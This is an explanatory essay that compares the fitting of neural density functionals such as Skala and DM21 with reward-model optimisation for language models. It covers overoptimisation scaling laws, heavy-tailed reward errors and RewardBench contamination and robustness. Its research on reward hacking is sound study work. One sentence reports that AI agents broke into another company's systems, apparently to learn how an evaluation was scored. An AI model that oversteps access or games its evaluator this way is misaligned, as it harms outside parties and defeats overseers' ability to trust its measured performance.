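MB16-43 contains molecules that a program assembled largely at random, with bonds that few chemists would draw. It should test whether a functional has learned general rules or only patterns specific to familiar molecules. B97M-V did much worse on this set than the constraint-based functionals, with more than twice r²SCAN's error. Fitting alone doesn't explain the gap, because ωB97M-V is also fitted and does about as well as r²SCAN.

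Skala's error on MB16-43 is only 2.57, but its training data included 1,960 decomposition energies of similar artificial molecules, from one of the sets the team exempted from the removal of overlaps. The result therefore shows that one network can learn strange molecules as well as ordinary ones when it has examples of both, but not that a network trained only on ordinary molecules would be accurate on strange ones. Retraining Skala without the 1,960 energies would test that directly. The outcome would hardly affect the overall score, because energies in MB16-43 are large and the weighting gives its errors little influence.

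### DM21 and the shapes of molecules

DM21, a neural functional that DeepMind published in 2021, shows that accurate energies do not guarantee accurate molecular shapes. To find a molecule's shape, a program moves the atoms until the energy stops falling, so it needs the slope of the energy as well as its value. Kulaev, Ryabov and colleagues (2025), in *On the practical applicability of modern DFT functionals for chemical computations*, tested DM21 on 35 small molecules, most of them in its training data. Its average energy error was 2.2 kilocalories per mole, against 3.8 for PBE0 and 4.0 for SCAN. But its bond lengths were no more accurate than SCAN's. With the larger of two basis sets, the average error was 0.63 picometres for DM21, 0.60 for SCAN and 0.95 for PBE0.

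DM21 was also awkward to run. Its energy ripples slightly as the atoms move, and a hydrogen molecule took 16 rounds to reach a self-consistent density, compared with four for SCAN. Kulaev and colleagues added similar noise to SCAN and found that it barely affected the forces on the atoms, so the ripples probably do not explain the bond lengths. A greater obstacle was that no program could calculate DM21's forces directly. The team had to move each atom slightly in every direction and recalculate the energy, which takes 61 calculations per step for a molecule of ten atoms. For very small systems, even a single DM21 calculation took longer than one with the coupled-cluster method that supplies the reference data.

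Skala had a similar weakness at first. After training on equilibrium structures and reaction paths, it predicted molecular shapes no better than PBE-type functionals do. Luise and colleagues then added about 19,000 energies of slightly distorted molecules, which in effect trained the network on how steeply the energy rises around each minimum. Skala's shapes became about as good as those of the best hybrids, although its average error is still around 0.8 picometres on the bond lengths that Kulaev's team used for DM21. Its calculations also converge much more reliably than DM21's, and about 99 per cent reach a self-consistent density at the first attempt.

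### Functionals overfitted to water

*Overfitting by design* (Alaa El-Din, v. Strachwitz and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gave up breadth. It added a small neural correction to the local-density approximation and fitted it to single water molecules, using five arrangements of the atoms for training and three to decide when to stop. On 112 other arrangements, the errors in atomization, ionization and total energy were all below 1 kilocalorie per mole. The density was also more accurate than PBE's or B3LYP's, but the fit had included a measure of density error.

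The correction gives up the uniform-gas limit, the usual justification for the local-density approximation. Its designers call the result unphysical but accept it because they want a functional only for water. For clusters of water molecules, the corrected functional was about as accurate as the uncorrected local-density approximation, so the overfitting brought no benefit just outside the training data but did little harm.

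They then trained the network further on a single number, the binding energy of two water molecules. The new version did about as well as PBE and B3LYP on clusters of up to 20 molecules, and better than both on the neutral clusters when the team extrapolated to a complete basis set. Most of its remaining error came from clusters with an extra or missing proton, which were not in its training data. A network trained on the binding energy alone, without the earlier training on single molecules, did worst in the complete-basis limit because it had learned to compensate for the limited basis set used in training.

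Even the successful version relies partly on cancellation of errors. It correctly ranked the arrangements of six-molecule clusters, while PBE and B3LYP did not. But when Alaa El-Din and colleagues split its energy into contributions from pairs and triples of molecules, both contributions were much too weak. Its record on neutral clusters supports using it for other neutral clusters, but not for ice under pressure or salt water.

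### Constraints without bonded molecules

Pokharel, Furness and colleagues (2022), in *Exact constraints and appropriate norms in machine learned exchange-correlation functionals*, tried the reverse of Skala's approach, with narrow data and a few imposed constraints. They trained four networks to copy SCAN using the curvature of the electron density in place of the electrons' kinetic energy. The training data were 20 atoms and ions plus the norms that SCAN's designers had used, and included no chemical bonds. One network had no imposed constraints, one treated the exchange energy of each spin separately as the exact theory requires, one obeyed the Lieb–Oxford bound at every point, and one met both constraints.

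The unconstrained network had an average error of 6.5 kilocalories per mole against reference atomization energies for 226 molecules, about the same as SCAN. The spin rule reduced this to 6.1. The error fell from 5.2 to 3.7 for molecules with unpaired electrons, but rose from 7.8 to 8.6 for the others. Imposing the Lieb–Oxford bound raised the average error to 10.3 without the spin rule and 8.8 with it. SCAN obeys the bound, so the bound does not rule out errors as low as SCAN's. Pokharel and colleagues attribute the increase to the formula they used to impose the bound, which forced the network to produce very large numbers in some places and very small ones in others.

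The networks that matched SCAN's overall accuracy still gave energies that differed from SCAN's by 6 to 8 kilocalories per mole on average, as much as SCAN's differ from the true values. The largest deviations were near the middle of bonds, where the density is high but almost flat, a combination that is rare in atoms. The networks were clearly worse than SCAN at predicting the spacing of atoms in solids, and only slightly better than PBE. The team concluded that the two constraints were not enough for the networks to apply what they had learned from atoms to bonded systems, and that the networks would need either more constraints or data on bonds.

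### Where data can replace proofs

Skala's designers broadened the training data so that fewer systems would fall outside it, rather than relying on exact constraints to guide the functional in those systems. This worked for molecules made of light elements, where the GMTKN55 score is strong enough evidence that a chemist need not prefer SCAN for its 17 constraints. The distorted structures show that the data had to cover the right properties as well as the right molecules.

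Akashi and colleagues give a reason to expect such a functional to work somewhat beyond its training set. Its input is only the electron density, not element labels, so molecules made of different atoms may give it similar inputs. But Skala's results for transition metals show that this benefit can be limited. The training set had only 35 energies involving these metals, and Skala's accuracy on most of the tests was middling. It was the worst of nine functionals on one set of bond energies, for two-atom metal molecules, and the best on another, for molecules containing palladium, although its training data had drawn on both sets.

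More data would probably help with many of these metals, but molecules in which several electron arrangements have nearly the same energy are a harder problem. Standard coupled-cluster calculations are less reliable for these molecules, so Luise and colleagues excluded them from most of the training data. Skala's average error was 4.6 kilocalories per mole on 17 such molecules, compared with 0.9 on 183 ordinary ones. Adding more training data from the same reference method would not solve this, because the labels would be doubtful. The problem is broader for reward models, because no calculation can label a preference to within a known error.

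Skala's training data also lacks solids, and the functional is not constrained to reproduce the uniform-gas limit, so PBE is still easier to trust for a metal.

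## Optimising against an approximation: electron densities and trained policies

Skala needed a second stage of training because a functional is also used to search for the density, so a prediction depends on the functional's errors at the density where the search ends. Training a language model against a reward model carries a similar risk, because it shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, and some of those scores are too high.

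### The rise and fall of gold reward

Measuring the effect of these errors directly would require people to judge thousands of responses at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treating its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these choices. They optimised a policy against each smaller model's score, the proxy reward, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and recorded both rewards.

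The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold reward closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes the initial rise and β the later decline. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so one can calculate the N at which the gold reward peaks. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Beyond a KL divergence of 25, a response picked at random would be better.

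Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then found that it also held up to 60,000. The other formula cannot hold at the very start of training, because its slope is infinite there. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

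Adding a KL penalty in training did not help much. The policy stopped closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was about the same as without the penalty, so the effect resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy itself to favour the preferred response in each pair. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these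 results too, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The problem remains without a separate reward model because these methods still fit the policy to a limited set of preferences.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold rewards, but they could not find a simple rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit:

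gain in gold reward ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The gain is the average gold reward of the trained policy minus that of the starting policy. σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards among possible responses, K is the KL divergence that the trainer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

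The proof treats the gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution and gives two upper bounds on the gain, the lower of which applies. The first comes from the KL divergence. Because the starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing among those gives only the average reward. At best, a policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which on average exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

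If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the data ceiling is 4.17σ. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons raises it by 4 per cent, to 4.33σ. With only 600 comparisons it would be 2.26σ, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the ceiling. The formula also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile, since with 300,000 comparisons, allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 cannot raise the ceiling further.

The limit levels off as K grows, whereas Gao's gold reward falls, and the proof suggests why. If a reward model scored every response at its expected gold reward given the data, any policy's average score would equal its expected gold reward, so optimising the score would never lower the expected gold reward. The fall must therefore occur because the scores of fitted reward models differ from these expected values, for instance by being too high for unfamiliar responses.

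Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the N at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for M.

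But a line in log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation, so the experiment hardly distinguishes log M from √(log M) for the smallest proxy. The larger proxies favoured √(log M) more clearly. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Under either rule, returns to more data diminish very quickly.

The theory fits the experiment less closely than the curves do. None of the responses to the new prompts appeared in the training comparisons, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough indicator of how well comparisons generalise to other prompts, but they did not measure p. They also used the gold reward to find the best N, which a developer who has only the proxy cannot do.

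### The cost of a small error

A simple example shows how an error in the function being optimised affects the result. Suppose the true function is a bowl of height kx²/2, with its lowest point at x = 0, and the approximation adds a slight tilt, gx. The approximation's lowest point is at x = −g/k, where the true height is g²/(2k). This excess height grows with the square of the error and is larger when the bowl is shallower.

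Vuckovic, Kozlowski and colleagues (2019), in *Density functional analysis*, work out the general version for density functionals. The tilt is the error in the potential, and the energy gaps between orbitals largely determine how steep the bowl is. Chen and colleagues use a convenient approximation,

density-driven error ≈ −Σ F²/Δ,

where the density-driven error is the part of the energy error due to a wrong density. The sum runs over pairs of an occupied and an empty orbital. F is the strength with which the error in the potential mixes the two, and Δ is the energy gap between them. If F is 0.01 hartree and Δ is 0.5 hartree, the pair contributes 0.0002 hartree, or 0.13 kilocalories per mole. With a gap of 0.05 hartree, the same error in the potential contributes ten times as much.

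A KL penalty leads to a similar formula for reward models. Let b be the weight of the penalty in the objective the trainer maximises. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/b), where r is its true reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective shows that any other policy scores lower than the best policy by exactly b times its KL divergence from the best policy.

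Now suppose the trainer uses a fitted reward instead. Its errors, divided by b, change the logarithms of the probabilities. For small changes, the KL divergence is half the variance of those changes, so

loss = b × KL(policy found, best policy) ≈ variance of the reward error / (2b).

In both formulas, the loss is a squared error divided by a measure of how strongly the system resists change. This measure is the energy gap for electron densities and the penalty weight for policies. Neither group of researchers draws this parallel, which is inferred here from their separate results. The parallel extends to harmless errors, since adding the same amount to every response's score leaves the policy unchanged, just as adding a constant to the potential leaves the density unchanged.

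Zhao and colleagues also show that when the errors are not small, the loss is at most the average squared reward error divided by b, where the average is over a policy intermediate between the one found and the best one. The squared error of a fitted reward is typically inversely proportional to the amount of data. If the starting policy produces sufficiently varied responses, halving an already small loss therefore takes about twice as much data, whereas earlier analyses suggested four times as much.

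### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that the starting policy gives equally often. Their true rewards are 1 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1 and 1.2. The table shows what happens if training finds the exact optimum.

| Penalty weight b | Average true reward, best policy | Average true reward, policy found | Loss in the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
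| 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.175 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.5, so training makes the responses worse in both cases, and much worse when the penalty is weak. As b approaches zero, the loss approaches 1, the full difference between the two responses.

The approximate formula works reasonably well at b = 1. The variance of the error under the best policy is 0.28, so the formula gives a loss of 0.14 instead of 0.175. At b = 0.1, it gives 0.0003 instead of 0.84, because the best policy almost never chooses the bad response and the error in that response's score adds very little to the variance. The formula is reliable only when the errors are small compared with b, and an error of 1.2 is far too large for a penalty of 0.1.

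One can also ask when training on a wrong reward is better than not training at all. If the policy stays close to its starting point, the penalised objective changes by about

(variance of the true reward − variance of the error) / (2b),

with both variances taken over the starting policy's responses. In the example the variances are 0.25 and 0.36, so at b = 1 the formula predicts a change of −0.055, which agrees with the exact result. The sign does not depend on b. For small changes, then, weakening the penalty increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, and cannot turn a useful reward model into a harmful one. For the gold reward to rise and then fall, the errors must become more important as the policy moves away from its starting point.

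Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy, only more slowly. They think most of the fall in gold reward comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, length might correlate with quality in ordinary responses, so a reward model could learn to favour long answers and keep favouring them after extra length has stopped helping.

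### Where the comparison breaks down

A chemist can't choose the energy gap the way a trainer chooses b, and can only check whether it is small. *Ions in solution*, a 2014 paper on correcting densities, recommends this check because a small error in the potential can shift the density a great deal when the gap is small. *Improving results by improving densities* (2022) cautions that the check sometimes raises a false alarm, since some stretched bonds have small gaps and no density-driven error. In a simple two-site model that Vuckovic and colleagues studied, the error vanishes whenever the sites are identical, because symmetry ensures that the approximation gives the right density. A trainer who worries about the reward model can raise b, but this also keeps the policy closer to its starting point and gives up some of the possible improvement.

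Chemists and trainers also use different parts of the result. A chemist usually wants the energy, which includes the functional-driven error. This error remains even with the exact density and is usually the larger part of the total error. A trainer keeps the policy and can discard the score, so the squared term is the trainer's whole loss but often a minor part of the chemist's error. A trainer who judges progress by the proxy reward will still be misled, because that score includes the reward model's errors.

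A more serious difference is that the search can go much further with a policy than with a density. The nuclei and the number of electrons largely determine a molecule's density, and even a poor functional usually gives one that resembles the exact density. A policy can produce any text, including responses unlike anything the annotators saw. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore depend on coverage, a measure of how well the starting policy's responses reveal errors in the scores of other responses. They propose collecting labels in two stages, first for responses from the starting policy and then for responses from a partly trained one. Skala's designers did something similar by training it on its own self-consistent densities. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final gold reward by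 βd log k, if α and β stayed the same across rounds.

Unlike electrons, a language model can also learn about its scorer. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to find out how an evaluation was scored.

### Selecting errors along with molecules

Chemists face a closer equivalent of best-of-N sampling when they calculate a property for thousands of molecules and pick the one with the best predicted value. The winner is likely to be a good molecule, but its error is also likely to be in its favour. Gao and colleagues give the formula for reward models, and it applies equally to molecules. If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the part of a candidate's predicted lead that is real is, on average,

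variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

Suppose a chemist uses a density functional to screen 10,000 molecules for strong binding to a gas. The true binding energies have a standard deviation of 5 kilocalories per mole, and the functional's errors have a standard deviation of 3. The top-ranked molecule's predicted binding will typically be about 22 kilocalories per mole above the average, but only 74 per cent of that difference, about 16.5, is real. The functional overestimates this molecule's binding by nearly 6, although its average error over all 10,000 molecules is zero. A benchmark of ordinary molecules would not reveal this bias, because it comes from selecting the molecule with the highest prediction. Chemists can correct for it by recalculating the leading candidates with a more accurate method.

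Selection becomes riskier when errors are larger for poor candidates than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this case for language models answering questions that have a right answer. Suppose a reward model's scores follow one normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-N sampling helps at first and then does harm. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

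N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about N = 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, it happens at about N = 3,000. A modest change in the spread of the wrong answers' scores can therefore determine whether sampling hundreds of responses is safe.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

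The danger from very large errors depends on how rare they are. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the distribution of errors affects best-of-N sampling when true quality has an upper limit and the errors do not depend on quality. With normally distributed errors, the true quality of the chosen response keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls exponentially with their size, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential, it eventually returns to the quality of a response picked at random, because an extremely high score is then almost always due to an extreme error.

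A KL penalty may not prevent this in reinforcement learning. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x². The starting policy then scores above 1,000 once in a million responses. A policy that does so once in a hundred raises its average score by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gets the same increase at a KL divergence of only 0.00015. Nearly all its responses would be the same as before, so their true quality would hardly change.

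Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice, and a reward model that overrates long answers would violate that assumption.

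Their tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string in 1 per cent of its responses would raise its average score by less than 0.03. Its KL divergence from the Llama model would be about 13, because the Llama model would almost never write such a string. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the reward models' errors are also light-tailed.

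In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave proxy rewards heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. With the eighth power, a score of 1 stays at 1 but a score of 2 becomes 256. With these rewards and a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. That score was much steadier with penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on responses whose probability has increased greatly. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because the team used the same penalty weight throughout and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than the KL divergence.

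This experiment also shows a weakness of fitting to rankings. Raising scores to a power in this way leaves their order unchanged, so the altered reward model would have the same pairwise accuracy on a benchmark as the original, and best-of-N sampling would choose the same responses. Of these, only reinforcement learning depends on the size of the differences between scores.

Gui and colleagues looked for failures of best-of-N sampling in existing data, which covered 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, including one of 340 billion parameters, choosing the top-scoring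 program was worse from the start than choosing at random. Developers can find such cases by checking whether the highest-scoring responses are correct, but only up to the number they have sampled, so a reward model that works well at N = 32 may still fail at N = 1,000.

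## Reward models that lead RewardBench

Developers usually have to choose a reward model before they know how a policy trained on it will turn out, so they rely on benchmark scores. The most widely used benchmark is RewardBench. Chemists ask whether a better score for a fitted functional means a better approximation or only a closer fit to the test, and RewardBench's history raises the same question about reward models.

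### From 89 per cent to over 95

RewardBench was a response to a weakness in earlier tests. These used ordinary human preferences, and annotators disagree so often that even a very good reward model could reach only about 60 to 70 per cent. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, therefore collected pairs in which one response is better for a reason somebody can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The four main sections contain 2,985 pairs:

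- 358 ordinary chat pairs;
- 456 harder ones, including rejected answers that look good but answer a slightly different question;
- 740 on safety, which test both refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous;
- 1,431 on reasoning, mostly correct programs paired with buggy versions.

ArmoRM led RewardBench in 2024 with an overall score of 89.0. It got 97 per cent of the ordinary chat pairs right and 77 per cent of the harder ones. By March 2025 the best reward models scored 95 per cent or more.

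Careful selection of training data produced part of this rise. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes 80,000 preference pairs filtered from a larger collection. Reward models trained on them took the lead on RewardBench, ahead of models trained on far more data. The paper concludes that developers need "precise alignment between datasets and evaluation criteria". Such alignment helps a model get a high score, but it makes the score weaker evidence, even if the training set contains none of the benchmark's items.

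Some RewardBench prompts did appear in the training data. Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, reported the overlap online as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. He traced it to prompts written by Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, which had been given an empty chat template and had filled in the user's request. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the RewardBench prompts, so Llama reproduced them.

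The Skywork team responded with a second version of the data, removing training examples that shared a run of more than seven words with RewardBench, according to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. *Skywork-Reward* reports that scores then rose in most categories, so the copied prompts can hardly explain the high results. But matching words finds only close copies, and a prompt can be reworded in many ways. Skala's designers had an easier task when they removed test molecules from their training data, because they could recognise a molecule by its bonds.

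### Twenty-eight harmless changes

Rewording can also test whether a reward model depends on the benchmark's exact form. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench's items in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the response. Others imitate everyday noise, with paraphrases, typing errors, or text converted to speech and back. A third group targets particular subjects, such as by renaming the variables in a program. A change may make a response slightly worse, but it usually affects both responses alike, so their ranking should stay the same.

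The team tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models. Seven gave each response a score, and three were language models that named the better response. Models of both types and all sizes lost accuracy, and some changes pushed accuracy below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

In every mathematics item on RewardBench, the correct solution gave its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution gave it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. A model that looked only at the format would have fallen from 100 per cent to zero, so this one evidently did judge the mathematics in most cases. But the format decided more than a fifth of the pairs. The original benchmark could not detect this, because the boxed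 answer was always the correct one. Similarly, a functional that gives a bad density can still score well on an energy benchmark when its errors happen to cancel for the molecules tested.

Some of the changes are weaker evidence about ordinary use than others. One adds the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one, which tests resistance to deception more than judgement. Llama wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked only a few for changes of meaning. The losses on typing errors and swapped formats are stronger evidence.

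### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. Their training data gave each response a score s. They generated a paraphrase of every response and minimised the average of

(r(original) − s)² + 10 × (r(original) − r(paraphrase))².

Suppose the right score, s, is 3. A model that scores the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.6 has a penalty of 0.04 + 3.6 = 3.64. A model that scores both 2.5 has a penalty of 0.25, although it is further from the right score on both. The objective can therefore favor consistent scores over more accurate ones.

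The results show this exchange. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original RewardBench items and on the changed ones.

| Section | Original items, standard training | Original items, paraphrase training | Changed items, standard training | Changed items, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
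| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Paraphrase training lowered accuracy on the original items in every section and raised it on the changed items in every section except safety. Most of the improvement was on items changed in ways unlike paraphrasing. In reasoning, the loss from paraphrases grew from 4.9 to 5.5 points, while the average loss from the other changes fell from 21.9 to 16.6. Adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the same scores had a smaller effect. In chat, a model trained this way scored 93.0 per cent on the original items and 80.8 on the changed ones.

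Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they refitted MN15 with a limit on its density error. Tightening the limit made the fitted energies worse. But their reference densities are correct answers calculated independently of the functional, whereas equal scores on paraphrases show only that a reward model is consistent. A reward model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly consistent, much as Hartree–Fock satisfies the constraints on correlation energy by having no correlation energy. Paraphrase training is therefore closer to imposing an exact constraint than to adding reference data, but it has weaker support than an exact constraint because nobody can prove that a machine-written paraphrase is exactly as good as the original.

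Accuracy on the original items would favour standard training, so the better test is how useful the reward model is. Wu and colleagues used the reward models from standard and paraphrase training to pick the best of 64 responses, and also to choose responses for training the policy further. In every comparison, a judge preferred the results of paraphrase training more often, in up to 59 per cent of cases. This is encouraging, but the judge was the same Llama model that had generated the paraphrases.

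The loss on the original items may also be avoidable. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained on two kinds of artificial pairs. In one, a language model rewrites a response to improve or worsen a single quality, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the other, two responses appear with an unrelated question, and the reward model learns to treat them as a tie. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 per cent and made the reward model more robust on reWordBench. Unlike training for consistency alone, training on the rewritten responses can teach a reward model what makes an answer good, within the limits of the language model's ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

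### Choosing among responses and training a policy

*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* criticizes a paper for presenting new reward models without using them to train a policy, which left readers unable to tell whether the models were useful. *RewardBench 2* takes up this question. Its 1,865 prompts are mostly unpublished requests from real users, and a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. A section on ties instead has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. In that section, scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

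Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of this drop may be due to the format, because a model must now rank the correct response above three others instead of one. A model that wins 90 per cent of pairwise comparisons would win three in a row only 73 per cent of the time, if the comparisons were independent. It is more suspicious that scores on the two benchmarks agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for those RewardBench 2's designers trained. RewardBench 2 describes this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

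Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page records results for 188 models and lists the newer benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, as not saturated. The top score is 84.1, from a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that this model was trained on 26 million selected preference pairs. The same team's earlier 8B model, trained on 80,000 pairs, scores 73.1.

These scores predict best-of-N sampling well. RewardBench 2 tested 113 reward models on choosing among 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests, including mathematics, code and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. A close relation is unsurprising because the benchmark involves nearly the same task, choosing the best of a few responses. The models also ranged from poor to excellent, so the correlation does not guarantee that the scores can separate two good ones.

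In training, however, a higher RewardBench 2 score did not always mean a better policy. The team trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, separately with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training. Low-scoring reward models produced weak policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good ones, averaging around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tulu family, although the 8B versions of both descend from the same base model. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the policy. Other benchmarks similarly failed to predict the outcome of training.

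*RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model and apply it to their own policy, instead of using the finished model. Similarly, chemists refit the constants in Grimme's dispersion correction for each functional, because the values that suit one may not suit another.

### Spread of scores

One reason accuracy may fail to predict training is that it ignores the distance between scores. In a simplified policy, each response has one adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Without a KL penalty, training changes the number at the rate

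probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

If all the responses the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, every rate is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a policy gives responses A and B about half the time each, and C almost never. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. One reward model scores them 1, 0.98 and −1, in the correct order. The average score is 0.99, so A's number grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Another reward model scores them 1, −1 and 0. It ranks B and C the wrong way round, so its pairwise accuracy is only 67 per cent, but its average score is 0 and A's number grows at a rate of 0.5, a hundred times as fast. Both models already use the whole range from −1 to 1, so it would be unfair to stretch the accurate model's scores to a wider one. The accurate model uses most of its range to separate A and B from C,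 which the policy almost never gives.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The variance is measured over the policy's own responses, so a reward model can be a good teacher for one policy and a poor one for another. This may partly explain why lineage mattered in the Tulu experiments, though the paper did not test that.

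They tested the effect of variance in a reward model's scores, treating ArmoRM's scores as the truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but the smallest variance, 0.11. Policies trained on the sixth model improved more slowly than those trained on less accurate models, including one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66 per cent of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

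The negative figure depends heavily on the artificial sixth model, and there were only six models in all. Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. For about the first two passes, some of the fitted models worked better than ArmoRM's own scores, but they lost this advantage as the true reward levelled off earlier or began to fall, as in Gao's over-optimisation experiments. Razin and colleagues also note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling.

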